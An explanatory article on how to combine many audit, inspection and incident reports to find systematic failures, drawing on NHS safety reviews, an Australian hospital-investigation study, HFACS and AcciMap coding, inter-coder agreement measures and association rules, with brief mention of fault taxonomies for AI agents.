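# Reading many audit and inspection reports together to find systematic failures

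## What is a synthesis of audit and inspection reports?

A synthesis of audit and inspection reports is a study of reports written by other people. An auditor, an inspector or an accident investigator usually explains one case, such as a hospital, a set of accounts or a crash. Someone doing a synthesis collects many such reports, sorts their contents under common headings, and looks for recurring problems, conditions that might explain them, and earlier advice that nobody followed. Other names for the practice include thematic review, aggregate analysis and multi-incident analysis.

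In September 2021 England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which had been running national investigations into patient safety since 2017, published *A thematic analysis of HSIB's first 22 national investigations*. HSIB's staff had noticed similar problems in very different clinical fields and went back to examine them properly. The investigations covered subjects as varied as surgeons implanting the wrong parts in joint replacements, children swallowing button batteries, and the care of chronically ill prisoners.

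Four reviewers reread the reports, marked the passages that held each investigation's main findings, and met to check that they had missed none. They classified each marked passage with an HSIB framework that describes how the design of work affects patients. Then they compared the investigations, drew maps of the themes, and discussed the maps with the investigators until everyone agreed on them. Finally, they sorted the 85 recommendations from the 22 investigations.

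The investigations fell into three themes. Eight concerned access to care and transitions between providers, such as when a teenager moves from child to adult mental health services. Six concerned communication and decision making. In one of these, staff had relied too heavily on early warning scores, which turn a patient's vital signs into a number. The remaining eight concerned checking at the point of care.

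That last group is the best example of what no single report could have shown. Someone investigating wrong joint parts sees confusing labels, someone investigating portable oxygen sees equipment that gives no clear sign that gas is flowing, and someone investigating swabs left inside women after childbirth sees a product that is hard to detect. Each problem has its own local remedy, but in all three a busy person must notice a mistake that the equipment or procedure made easy to make. HSIB concluded that telling staff to be more vigilant does not work, and that designers should reduce the need for staff to check. Only reading the reports together showed how widely responsibility was scattered, since the 85 recommendations had gone to 38 different bodies.

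The theme counts of eight, six and eight add up to 22, so HSIB placed each investigation under exactly one theme. Its investigation into failures to communicate unexpected X-ray and scan findings sits under access to care, so communication must have failed in more than the six cases listed under communication. The reviewers sorted the recommendations into six categories: identifying hazards, managing known risks, monitoring performance, evaluating interventions, training, and promoting safety. They took these categories from safety management in industries such as aviation to see whether the scheme would help, and then suggested that the NHS explore safety management systems. Because the categories are so broad and one recommendation could go into several, a good fit is weak evidence for that suggestion. HSIB also acknowledged that 22 incidents it had selected itself could not give a comprehensive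 picture of what is unsafe in healthcare.

The approach has still spread. NHS England's *Thinking thematically* (2022), a short guide for health and care staff, lists the HSIB report as a template. HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), published a similar review of electronic patient records in 2025. It has also begun rereading everything the two bodies produced from April 2017 to April 2026 for a review titled *Safety accountability and oversight thematic review*.

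### The basic terms

An audit compares evidence with criteria. The *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, from the 2007 edition of the US government's auditing standards, describe an audit's objectives as questions about a programme that auditors answer by making this comparison. Later revisions have replaced that edition, most recently *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) from GAO, the audit office that serves Congress. An inspection is usually more physical. An inspector visits a ward or a factory and records how it measures up to a standard on the day. An incident investigation starts from something that has gone wrong and works backwards. It relies on a theory, set out in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, that errors have several causes and that repairing hidden weaknesses in the organisation will make further errors less likely. An evaluation assesses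 how well something performs, often with tests that the evaluators design themselves.

Inspectors and auditors also write up places where they find nothing wrong, so a reader can work out the denominator, meaning the number of inspections in which a finding could have appeared. Investigators write only after a failure, so even if a hundred investigations mention understaffing, the reader cannot tell how many understaffed wards had no accident.

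Two newer kinds of report can be synthesized in the same way. AI incident reports describe events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, under wider definitions, near harm. In third-party evaluations, an outside body assesses an AI system or its developer.

A finding is a single problem or fact that any of these people records in a report. American government auditors build a finding from four elements: the criterion (what should be so), the condition (what is so), the cause and the effect. A contributing factor is a condition that, in the investigators' judgement, helped to cause an incident. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The bureau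 defines "probable" as a likelihood of 66 per cent or more. A body that accepted any likelihood over 50 per cent would list more contributing factors on the same facts.

The ATSB's reports can also list factors that fall short of its threshold for contributing factors, under the label "other factors that increased risk". The bureau warns that many of these may have contributed, but the evidence did not establish whether they did. A tally of only the contributing factors will therefore be too low.

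A recommendation is a change that a report's authors ask somebody, named or not, to make. Counting recommendations is not the same as counting problems. The ATSB, for example, issues a formal recommendation only if it is still concerned that an organisation has not dealt adequately with a safety issue, so it may issue none for a serious fault that an airline fixes during the investigation.

### Recurring findings, common causes and systematic failures

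A recurring finding is one that appears in several reports, for whatever reason. A common cause is one condition that causes several apparently separate failures. A systematic failure comes from a lasting feature of an organisation, a process or a sector, and will return until somebody changes that feature. People easily confuse the three, usually by assuming that a recurring finding is a systematic failure.

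A finding can recur across many reports, and have a common cause, without being systematic. The *Canadian Incident Analysis Framework*, a 2012 manual for hospitals, mentions equipment that staff sterilise incorrectly for a period of time. Suppose that a steriliser runs too cool for six days after a botched repair, and that surgeons use its instruments on forty patients. Forty incident forms now record the same finding, yet the problem may never come back once an engineer corrects the temperature. It would be systematic if the hospital routinely returned repaired sterilisers to use without testing them. A reader can't tell from the forty forms whether it does, because they all describe the same event.

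HSSIB's review of patient records describes a hospital that discovered, after a GP contacted it, that for about a year some discharge summaries had not been sent. The unit where the harmful incident began used the same software as the rest of the trust, but nobody there had clearly defined how staff should sign off a summary. The failure was systematic because it recurred for as long as this gap in the process remained, but only within that unit, since other wards signed off their summaries differently. A claim that a failure is systematic should therefore always specify where it applies.

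Findings that look unrelated can have the same cause. In an example from NHS England, a hospital requires the nurse in charge to hold the keys to the controlled drugs, but its intensive care unit has a drug cupboard in each of eight patient bays. One report might record a late dose, and another an interrupted handover. A reader who codes the first as "medication" and the second as "communication" will miss the rule that caused both.

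Findings can also recur because of where investigators focus their attention. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covers 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services. Of the contributing factors in them, 677, or 47 per cent, concerned the people involved in the clinical processes rather than other levels of the system. That percentage may partly reflect investigators' habits as well as the causes of the incidents. According to the Canadian framework, investigators naturally focus on the point where patient and carer meet, and have to make an effort to examine policies and working conditions.

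Repetition is not strictly necessary either. The ATSB uses the term "safety issue" for a factor that could endanger future operations and that belongs to an organisation or a system rather than to one person or one moment. Its investigators can identify a safety issue from a single accident if they examine the organisation closely enough.

### The stages of a synthesis

HSSIB's review of electronic patient records (the software that holds notes, test results and prescriptions) is a convenient example to follow because its two reviewers published their counts.

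1. Choose the corpus. The reviewers settle a question and write rules for which reports get in. HSSIB considered every report that it and HSIB had published or had in final draft by the end of May 2025, and defined which software counted. The reviewers went through 112 executive summaries, searched for key words where a summary did not mention patient records, and had a second person check the exclusions. That left 63 reports.
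2. Extract. From each report they pull the passages that carry findings, contributing factors and recommendations. HSSIB used executive summaries for the broad picture and the full text of 50 reports for the detail. Summaries save time, at the price of whatever their writers left out.
3. Code. Each passage gets a category under written rules, the codebook. HSSIB's reviewers built a first set of categories from 40 reports. In the full-text round they divided the 50 between them and both read only a tenth, about five reports, which is a thin basis for judging whether they would have agreed on the rest.
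4. Count and connect. The reviewers count how often each category appears and ask which categories appear together. The design of the record system was a problem in 38 of the 63 reports, its implementation in 31, and the lack of a system or function in 26. These add up to 95, so at least 16 reports involved more than one of the three. None of the figures is a failure rate for the software, since a report had to concern patient records to be in the corpus at all.
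5. Test. NHS England advises reviewers to look for evidence that challenges their hypothesis and to compare different kinds of data. HSSIB presented its findings to the people who had carried out the original investigations and then to outside bodies. This is a good way to catch misreadings, though the original investigators are not well placed to spot what their own reports have in common by omission.
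6. Recommend. HSSIB set its themes against 29 recommendations and 26 less formal "safety observations" from the earlier reports. It found that the risks had persisted in spite of national action, and it added just one new observation, asking national bodies to clarify terms such as "usability" and to share guidance on design. Such restraint has support: the Canadian framework prefers a few well-aimed recommendations to a long list of weak ones.
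7. Follow up. Somebody checks whether the addressees acted and whether the action helped. HSIB did neither in its 2021 analysis and called the missing monitoring a gap; HSSIB's *Building a safer future for patients* now counts eleven recommendations as fully implemented and closed, while cautioning that activity is not impact.

In practice, reviewers don't always follow the stages in order. When a report at the fourth stage doesn't fit the categories, they often go back and change them, and then have to recode the reports they had already finished.

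### How it differs from root cause analysis and systematic reviews

Root cause analysis takes one event and keeps asking why it happened. The investigators can visit the ward, handle the syringe and interview the nurse, and the Canadian framework allows up to 90 days for a full analysis. People who make a synthesis work mostly from documents, so they are limited by what the first investigators asked. For example, many of HSSIB's reports recorded the lack of a record system or function as a problem, but the original investigators had done little to find out why it was missing. The review could therefore offer only the reasons that some of them had happened to note, such as money and IT infrastructure. However, because a synthesis covers many incidents, it can show patterns of contributing factors that are invisible in any one of them. According to the Canadian framework, it can also show which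 earlier recommendations did or did not work.

A systematic review of research looks more similar, with its search rules, inclusion criteria and pairs of readers, but it uses different material. Researchers choose whom to study, ideally alongside a comparison group, and report an estimate with a margin of error. A reviewer can then pool the estimates in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Incident reports seldom contain anything to pool. The Canadian framework likens the joint reading of completed incident analyses to a meta-analysis with less precise statistics. This understates the difference, since HSIB's eight investigations into checking have no effect size or margin of error. They also describe only occasions when the checking failed. A careful reviewer of research can usually tell when two papers draw on the same patients, but a hospital, a coroner and a national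 body may each write up one death under a different title, and an unwary reader will count it three times.

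## How are the findings of many reports made comparable?

Investigators have no common vocabulary. One may write that a nurse did not call for help in time, and another that a ward had no clear rule about when to call a doctor. They may mean the same problem, so coders must decide which heading each passage belongs under before anyone can count the problem.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), the Australian paper by Lorelle Bowditch and sixteen colleagues, explains its coding rules in unusual detail. In it, 47 per cent of the coded material concerned the people involved in an incident. Several of the coding choices could have greatly changed that figure or the others reported with it.

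### Choosing the reports and the unit

Bowditch and colleagues asked New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland for a complete list of investigations from 2022 and 2023 into incidents at the highest level of harm. They could not get some of the reports. Some in Queensland were legally protected, New South Wales left out certain types, such as rapid reviews of COVID-19 cases, and Victoria withheld investigations of "high public interest". The researchers divided the remaining reports by type of incident and type of investigation, then drew a stratified random sample of 100 per state to keep a similar mix. The quota gives each state equal weight, however many serious incidents it had. The exclusions may matter more, because health services are particularly likely to investigate incidents of high public interest thoroughly.

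The next step is to choose the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one item. It can be a whole report. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* scores each Korean accident report 1 or 0 in each of eight categories. A report that lists poor training as a cause five times gets a single 1, the same as a report that mentions it in passing as a contributory cause.

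The unit counted can also be a sentence. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) marked every sentence that described a cause in the analysis chapters of 35 railway reports from three Scandinavian investigation boards. The median report had 78 such sentences at one board, 33 at another and 6 at the third. The board with the longest reports wrote 14 of the 35 but supplied 1,043 of the 1,576 marked sentences, so pooled percentages would mostly have described that board. Cedergren and Petersen therefore calculated the percentages separately for each board. Counting sentences also counts a cause again whenever the investigators repeat it, though Cedergren and Petersen thought this seldom happened.

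Bowditch and colleagues used the single contributing factor as the unit for one half of their study and the single recommendation for the other. They copied the exact wording of everything that a report labelled as a contributing factor or a finding. They also copied the "lessons learnt", which are problems that the investigators noticed but did not think had contributed to the incident, and put both in one dataset as "contributing factors". This suited their purpose, which was to see how much of the system the investigators had considered. But because the dataset includes problems that the investigators did not think had contributed, its totals are not comparable with those of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which uses a threshold of 66 per cent.

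Researchers extract a report's exact wording instead of paraphrasing it, so that a second person can check the code and they can recode the passage if the categories change. Using the exact wording also keeps the report's content separate from the coder's guesses. The clinicians who coded the incidents in *Patient safety in prisons* followed a strict form of this rule and made no inferences. Under such a rule, the coder may not enter understaffing if a report describes one nurse looking after twenty patients but never mentions staffing.

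Looser extraction finds far more factors. *A Qualitative Analysis of Contributory Factors to Serious Incidents* (Khodabux and Kiani, 2024) identified 606 factors in 30 reports from an English mental health trust, or about 20 per report, compared with 3.1 in Bowditch and colleagues' study. The patients and the reports were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the method, because a list headed "contributing factors" is usually much shorter than one a reader could draw up from the whole report.

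### Categories and the codebook

In deductive coding, researchers choose the categories before reading the reports, usually taking them from a theory. In inductive coding, they read first and create categories from what they find, as HSSIB's reviewers did with their first 40 reports on patient records. Deductive coding makes studies easier to compare, and it can reveal an empty category, which is sometimes the most interesting result. However, a problem that the theory does not cover ends up under "other" or in the nearest available category. Inductive coders will catch that problem, but two teams reading the same reports may well create different categories.

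Most people mix the two. Khodabux and Kiani sorted their factors with an existing scheme, the Yorkshire Contributory Factors Framework, and then looked for themes across the sorted material. Cedergren and Petersen took their main categories from theory but wrote their rules for recognising a cause only after they had read every report once. They defined a cause as something necessary for the accident but not sufficient by itself, and told coders to look for four kinds:

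- a deviation or deficiency, such as a broken part or a driver who did not follow a procedure
- pressure, such as a shortage of time or money
- ambiguity, such as a misunderstanding
- a variation in conditions where nothing went wrong as such, for example when well-designed equipment interacted with something else in an unexpected way

About three quarters of the sentences were of the first kind. A coder looking only for that kind would have missed the rest without noticing.

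A usable codebook entry has a name, a definition, typical phrases, and a rule for cases that could also fit another category. In the Korean study, for instance, "insufficient training on operational rules" is a typical phrase for the organisational training category.

Codebooks change during the work because coders keep finding passages that the rules do not cover. Bowditch and colleagues met weekly to discuss doubtful cases and wrote each decision into a new numbered version. When they decided that "sharing learning" deserved its own category among the recommendations, they recoded every earlier item to which it applied, so that items from before and after the change followed the same rules.

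The researchers also discussed how to tell an organisation's policies from more local protocols and practices. This distinction affects the results. The codebook placed local protocols and job aids under "tools and technology", where they accounted for 245 classifications, or 17 per cent of the total. The organisational level accounted for 19 per cent, which the researchers remark is low. If they had counted local protocols as part of the organisation, which is a reasonable way to treat a hospital's written rules, the organisational share would have been about 36 per cent and tools and technology would have dropped from 23 per cent to 6.

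### HFACS and AcciMap

Researchers who code deductively often borrow one of two schemes from accident research. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) comes from military aviation and builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up like the holes in slices of cheese. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, liked the model but objected that Reason had never defined the holes. They drew up a list of these weaknesses from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from the US Army, the Air Force and the civil authorities. HFACS has four levels, and the categories below follow the chart in Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*.

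| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | A crew busy with a burned-out warning light does not notice that the aircraft is descending |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; poor teamwork; poor personal readiness | Tired pilots stop telling each other what they are doing |
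| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a problem; supervisory violations | A supervisor sends two inexperienced pilots together into bad weather at night |
| Organizational influences | Resource management; organizational climate; organizational process | Budget cuts reduce training and flying hours |

The HFACS definitions are more exact than the category names suggest. A pilot flying at night over dark, featureless ground may have the illusion of being higher than he is. Under HFACS, the perceptual error is what he does in response to the illusion, not the illusion itself. An exceptional violation is one that is out of character for the person and that management would not tolerate, even if it isn't extreme. A routine violation is a habit that management tolerates, like driving slightly over the speed limit.

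Wiegmann and Shappell applied the scheme to American commercial accidents from 1990 to 1996 and could fit every human cause in the records into it. This is only modest evidence for the scheme, since a category as wide as "organizational process" will fit almost anything. A more serious limitation is that nearly every heading in HFACS names something unsafe, inadequate or substandard. It therefore has no obvious place for the fourth kind of cause in the railway study, where everybody acted sensibly and their combined actions still led to an accident.

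AcciMap, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, is primarily a way of diagramming an accident. The analyst places each factor on one of several levels, with government at the top, then regulators and associations, then the company and its management, and finally the staff, equipment and physical events at the bottom. Lines connect each factor to the factors it influenced. Tracing these causes is a separate task from coding, so people who only want to code the factors keep the levels and leave out the lines. Cedergren and Petersen reduced the levels to three: a macrolevel for government, regulators and associations, a mesolevel for the company, and a microlevel for staff and equipment.

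The schemes differ most at the top, where HFACS stops at the organisation and AcciMap continues to a macrolevel. Suppose that ten railway reports mention unclear national rules about who is responsible for safety at level crossings. AcciMap places these findings together at the macrolevel, where a reader will notice the cluster. HFACS has no proper place for them, so a synthesis that uses it unaltered can hardly conclude that a regulator is at fault. AcciMap is weaker at the bottom, because its levels show where a factor sits but do not distinguish a slip of the hand from a deliberate violation. Bowditch and colleagues therefore filled in AcciMap's levels with categories from a healthcare model, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS). This gave them six headings: the external environment, the organisation, persons, tasks, tools and technology, and the internal environment.

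Other fields have made their own versions of HFACS. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites it as a precedent and proposes a scheme for AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The scheme has three groups of causes: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools and web pages that an agent uses, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. The paper acknowledges that the first two can overlap. A badly specified reward, the signal that steers an AI system's training, might be a fault of the system or of the way somebody defined the task, and the paper advises analysts to choose whichever heading, or both, best points to a remedy. That is sensible advice for investigating one incident, but it makes counts across a hundred incidents less reliable, since two coders with different remedies in mind will classify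 the same fault differently.

### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out how often this happens, researchers have two people code the same items separately and compare the results. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which they agree. It flatters them, because two people who code at random will also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

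kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two coders each go through 100 findings and decide whether each one concerns training.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 30 + 50 = 80 of the 100 findings, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder kept the same proportions (40 per cent yes, 60 per cent no) but answered at random. Both would say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and no with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. The shortcut for two-by-two tables in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the same answer: 2 × (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / (40 × 60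 + 60 × 40) = 2,800 / 4,800.

The coders could have exceeded chance agreement by at most 48 points, and they exceeded it by 28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies these labels to agreement between surgeons reading scans, but describes them as arbitrary.

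Kappa depends heavily on how common the category is. Suppose the coders again agree on 80 of 100 findings, but training is now a rare subject, with 2 joint yeses, 78 joint noes and 10 disagreements each way. Each coder now says yes 12 times, chance agreement rises to 0.79, and kappa falls to 0.05. When one coder says yes, the other usually says no. The low kappa is a fair warning, because almost all of the 80 per cent agreement comes from findings that plainly have nothing to do with training.

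*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes another way to define chance, in which each coder tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement with two categories is always 0.50. Under that definition, both sets of coders would score 0.60. To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know which formula produced it and how often the category occurred.

Coders usually agree less when categories are finer. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, two coders' agreement was 0.69 when they sorted patients' accounts into broad domains and 0.55 when they sorted them into specific problems. They measured agreement with a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories. Making categories broad can produce a high score, but it also makes the results somewhat less useful.

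Coders can also disagree about which sentences to categorise. When Cedergren and Petersen had a newcomer recode about a third of their reports, the two coders overlapped on only 80 per cent of the sentences they counted as causes. They put 96 per cent of those shared sentences on the same level, and the study's excellent agreement score of 0.95 (on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) measures only this second step. Agreement across both steps was about 77 per cent.

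Finally, ordinary kappa assumes that each item goes into exactly one category. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains this assumption and offers a version for items with several codes. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* tested agreement on only the first code in each report, not the second or third, and reported a kappa of 0.73. Reviewers can also treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, as in the training example, and publish one kappa for each.

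### What the Australian study counted

The 300 investigations contained 923 contributing factors, counting lessons learnt as factors. The average was 3.1 per investigation, but 70 investigations had none, so the other 230 averaged about four. The investigations made 1,006 recommendations in total, though 42 made none. Twenty-nine investigations, about a tenth of the sample, produced neither a factor nor a recommendation.

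Many factors received more than one classification, so the 923 factors produced 1,458 classifications. Of these, 677 were at the level of persons, which is 46.4 per cent, although the paper gives 47. Tools and technology accounted for 333, the organisation for 19 per cent, and the external and internal environments for about 2 per cent each. By subtraction, tasks accounted for roughly 7 per cent.

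The 47 per cent is therefore a share of classifications, not of factors, although Bowditch and colleagues write in their discussion that person-level factors appeared in "47% of CFs". If a coder classifies one factor under persons and another under persons, tools and organisation, half of the four classifications are about persons, but both factors have a personal element. In the Australian data, the share of factors with a personal element would be 73 per cent (677 of 923) if no factor received two person-level codes. If some did, the share is lower, but the published totals do not show by how much.

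In 32 of the 300 investigations, or 11 per cent, every classification was at the level of persons. This level is broader than its name suggests. It includes 317 classifications for the care team (typically communication) and 249 for individual staff (typically their decisions). The remaining 111 cover everything else, including the patient's own medical condition. The 47 per cent is therefore not the proportion of incidents in which investigators blamed the staff.

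The recommendations need the same care. Using criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the researchers graded each one by how far it depends on people changing their behaviour. One strong recommendation was to alter an electronic form so that only a senior doctor could change the criteria for an emergency call. A medium one was to review the programme of safety meetings, and a weak one was to share the lessons with a department. The 1,006 recommendations produced 1,314 classifications: 82 strong (6 per cent), 665 medium (51 per cent), 560 weak (43 per cent) and 7 that fitted no category. Yet 61 investigations, a fifth of the total, contained at least one strong recommendation. The grades are predictions from a checklist and don't show whether weak recommendations fail in practice.

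The paper reports two excellent kappas, 0.95 and 0.82, for agreement on the type of incident, such as a fall or a medication error, and on a finer division of those types. Neither measures agreement on contributing factors or recommendations. Two researchers classified 20 investigations together and 40 separately, and one of them then classified the rest. Forty is a small sample, as shown by the confidence interval for the higher kappa, which runs from 0.884 to 1.02 even though kappa cannot exceed 1.

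Five researchers divided the reports between them to code the factors and recommendations, and only one person coded each report. The main safeguard was the weekly meetings, chaired by a patient safety expert. Such meetings settle passages that a coder raises as doubtful, but they don't help with a passage that one coder has confidently put in a category where the other four would not. In *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, which presents a medical version of HFACS, two experts independently coded all 180 reports and a third reviewed the result.

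So the 47 per cent and the 6 per cent come without any measure of agreement. Random mistakes would probably not change the overall pattern. About 200 classifications, or one in seven, would have to move from persons to the organisational level for the two to be equal. A shared misunderstanding of the codebook could cause that, but independent mistakes by five people could not. The 6 per cent for strong recommendations also fits the usual range of 3 to 8 per cent that Bowditch and colleagues found in earlier research.

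### Do the figures describe incidents or investigators?

Even if the coding were perfect, coders would still be working with material that investigators had already selected. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals to identify each one's assumptions about how accidents happen. All eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which, roughly, several chains of cause and effect combine to produce an accident. They argued that the causes investigators find will reflect the model in the manual, and that these causes then become the things to fix. If they are right, a finding that people are the most common factor in 300 reports may reflect what investigators habitually write down rather than what most often causes accidents.

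This might happen partly because any chain of causes can go back indefinitely, so an investigator must stop somewhere. Cedergren and Petersen quote three stopping points from Rasmussen: when the information runs out, when the investigator reaches something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, and when a cure is available. An investigator is likely to reach all three early. Investigators usually have plenty of information about the nurse on duty and little about a budget decision made four years before. "Did not follow the procedure" is a familiar explanation, and retraining is a cure a hospital can order the same week.

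Manuals are only indirect evidence of what investigators do, and the railway study suggests that they may not matter much. Two of the three boards used formal investigation methods and the third used no specific method. Microlevel causes (staff, equipment and physical events) made up 72 and 68 per cent of the total at the first two boards and 78 per cent at the third. In interviews, Cedergren and Petersen learned that most investigators had been train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic managers, and concluded that people tend to look for causes where their own expertise lies. This explanation is plausible, but three boards and six interviews are too few to establish it. It also fits the objection, except that the investigator's background, rather than the manual, supplies the model.

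Comparing investigations is more informative when they cover the same incident. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) examines a death that three Swedish bodies had investigated. A heart patient was recovering from surgery in 2010 when her intensive care unit ran short of beds. Doctors moved her for the night to another unit, where staff did not connect the monitor properly for her pacemaker, and a nurse later found her lifeless. The hospital investigated for four months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator took 24 months, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

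The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes of the death, and their lists were almost the same, although Wrigstad and colleagues had expected that bodies with such different purposes might explain it differently. Both lists covered a poor handover, unclear arrangements for patients lodged in another unit, and problems with the monitoring and with the staff's capacity to do it. All the causes were inside the hospital and within roughly the last six hours of the patient's life. The regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's account and added no causes of its own. It noted that bed shortages recur in most organisations that do this kind of surgery, but no one asked why they recur.

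The agreement of three bodies would be only weak confirmation that the causes were local, since the hospital's report was a main source for the later investigations.

 And the bed shortage, without which nobody would have moved the patient, is not on either list of causes.

Bowditch and colleagues take the 47 per cent figure as a fact about investigators. They point out that investigators claimed to follow a systems approach in almost every report, yet only four of the 300 investigations used AcciMap, while 117 used root cause analysis, by far the most common method. They infer that investigators still think in simple chains that end with a person. That may well be right, but the percentage can't prove it, because nobody knows what a thorough investigation of the same 300 incidents would have found. They also compare the hospital reports, which had a median of two factors per incident, with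 aviation, where human factors experts often identify 15 or 16, but the events in aviation are quite different. Although the figure is good evidence of what Australian investigators write, it is therefore poor evidence of what causes harm in Australian hospitals.

Researchers who want to know about the incidents themselves can go back to the raw evidence. In the Swedish case, about six months after the incident, staff told the accident authority that they had detected no alarms from the patient. The manufacturer's files showed that somebody had silenced four red alarms from the control centre. A coder with only the interviews might have blamed the equipment instead of asking why staff silence alarms. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* codes both the first description of each incident and the manufacturer's account after the investigation, which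 shows what the investigation changed.

Patients are another source. The double-coded sample in *Getting the whole story* contained 127 events, with 108 reports from patients and 60 from staff, so at most 41 events can have been reported by both groups. The sample started from complaints and was bound to favour what patients had noticed, but 67 events with no matching staff report is still a lot. Raw evidence has limits too, because the first investigators chose whom to interview, and much of what they did not collect will have been lost.

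It would also help to compare investigation methods directly, which Bowditch and colleagues leave to future research. Splitting their sample by method would not be a fair comparison, because the states have different rules about which methods to use and the incidents differ too. A fairer test would give the same case file to several teams, each trained in a different method, and have coders classify the factors in each report without knowing which team wrote it. If the share of person-level factors changed with the method, the incident could not explain the difference.

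The easiest remedy is to code what the reports leave out. Under the Korean codebook, a category gets a 0 unless the report names it as a cause, so a 0 for training can mean either that the investigators found training adequate or that they never considered it. A separate code for "not examined" would distinguish the two, and it would often be needed. *Experience feedback committees* reports that only 21 of 91 root cause analyses in hospital departments had searched all seven areas that their method prescribes. Seventy per cent had explored organisational causes and 33 per cent patient-related causes. Anyone who counted patient-related causes across all 91 would be assuming that there were none in the two thirds where nobody had looked for them.

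It is hard to decide which omissions count, because a reader with a theory can always think of another question. Wrigstad and colleagues list many, including why a patient needs a different monitor when she moves between two units of one hospital, and whether anyone can be expected to absorb a manual of more than 350 pages. These are good questions, but they come from the researchers' own ideas about accidents, so a critic could say that the researchers also find what they look for. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) offers a more systematic way to search for such gaps in air traffic organisations, where everyday pressures affect even advanced investigation methods. For a synthesis, the fairest list is probably the one in the investigators' own manual, since they had already agreed to ask those questions.

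## How can a synthesis show which causes act together?

After coding the findings, reviewers usually count them and rank the categories. A ranked list treats each category separately, so reviewers can miss a fault that connects several. Suppose a hospital's incident reports mention tired staff 60 times, missed checks 45 times and a new shift rota 8 times. The hospital will probably start with tiredness and checking. But if the rota tires people, and tired people skip checks, the main problem is the rota. It came last because few investigators asked why the staff were tired.

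Reviewers can look for causes that act together by counting which findings appear in the same reports, though this does not show which finding led to which. They can also merge the causal links that analysts have drawn for single accidents into one network. These links have a direction, but it depends on the analysts' judgement.

### Counting findings that appear together

Suppose that factor A appears in 50 of 200 reports and factor B in 40. The ranked list would look the same whether they shared no reports or 40. If they share 25, three numbers describe the association rule "reports with A tend to have B":

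- Support is the share of all reports that contain both factors: 25 / 200 = 12.5 per cent.
- Confidence is the share of reports with A that also contain B: 25 / 50 = 50 per cent.
- Lift is the confidence divided by B's share of all reports. B appears in 40 of 200, or 20 per cent, so the lift is 50 / 20 = 2.5.

If A and B were unrelated, they would share about 10 reports (20 per cent of 50) and the lift would be 1. Confidence can mislead without this comparison. If B had appeared in 100 of the 200 reports, chance alone would predict a confidence of 50 per cent. Confidence also depends on direction, since from B to A it is 25 / 40, or 62.5 per cent, while lift is the same both ways.

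A high lift may come from the way people wrote the reports. Suppose half of the 200 reports are a page long and never mention either factor, so the 50 reports with A and the 40 with B are all among the other 100. Even if A and B are unrelated within those 100, about 50 × 40 / 100 = 20 reports will have both, which gives a lift of 2. Reviewers can check for this by calculating the lift separately for long and short reports. If the association remains, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else, such as the rota, may cause both.

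Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, applied association rules to faults in the software behind AI agents, which use a language model to plan actions and external tools to carry them out. They collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 public projects, then sampled 385 faults, keeping the same mix of project types. They gave each fault a type, a symptom (what the developer saw go wrong) and a root cause.

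To find the rules they used the Apriori algorithm, which saves work by ignoring rare categories, since a pair can't be more common than either of its members. They kept rules with a confidence of at least 30 per cent. The five strongest rules from symptom to root cause were these:

| Symptom | Root cause | Faults with both | Confidence | Approximate lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 | 93% | 4.2 |
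| Build errors | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 | 56% | 2.6 |
| Agent behaviour anomalies | State management complexity | 12 of 24 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Language model interaction errors | Model interface instability | 10 of 22 | 45% | 3.9 |
| Unhandled exceptions | Error propagation failures | 19 of 45 | 42% | 5.3 |

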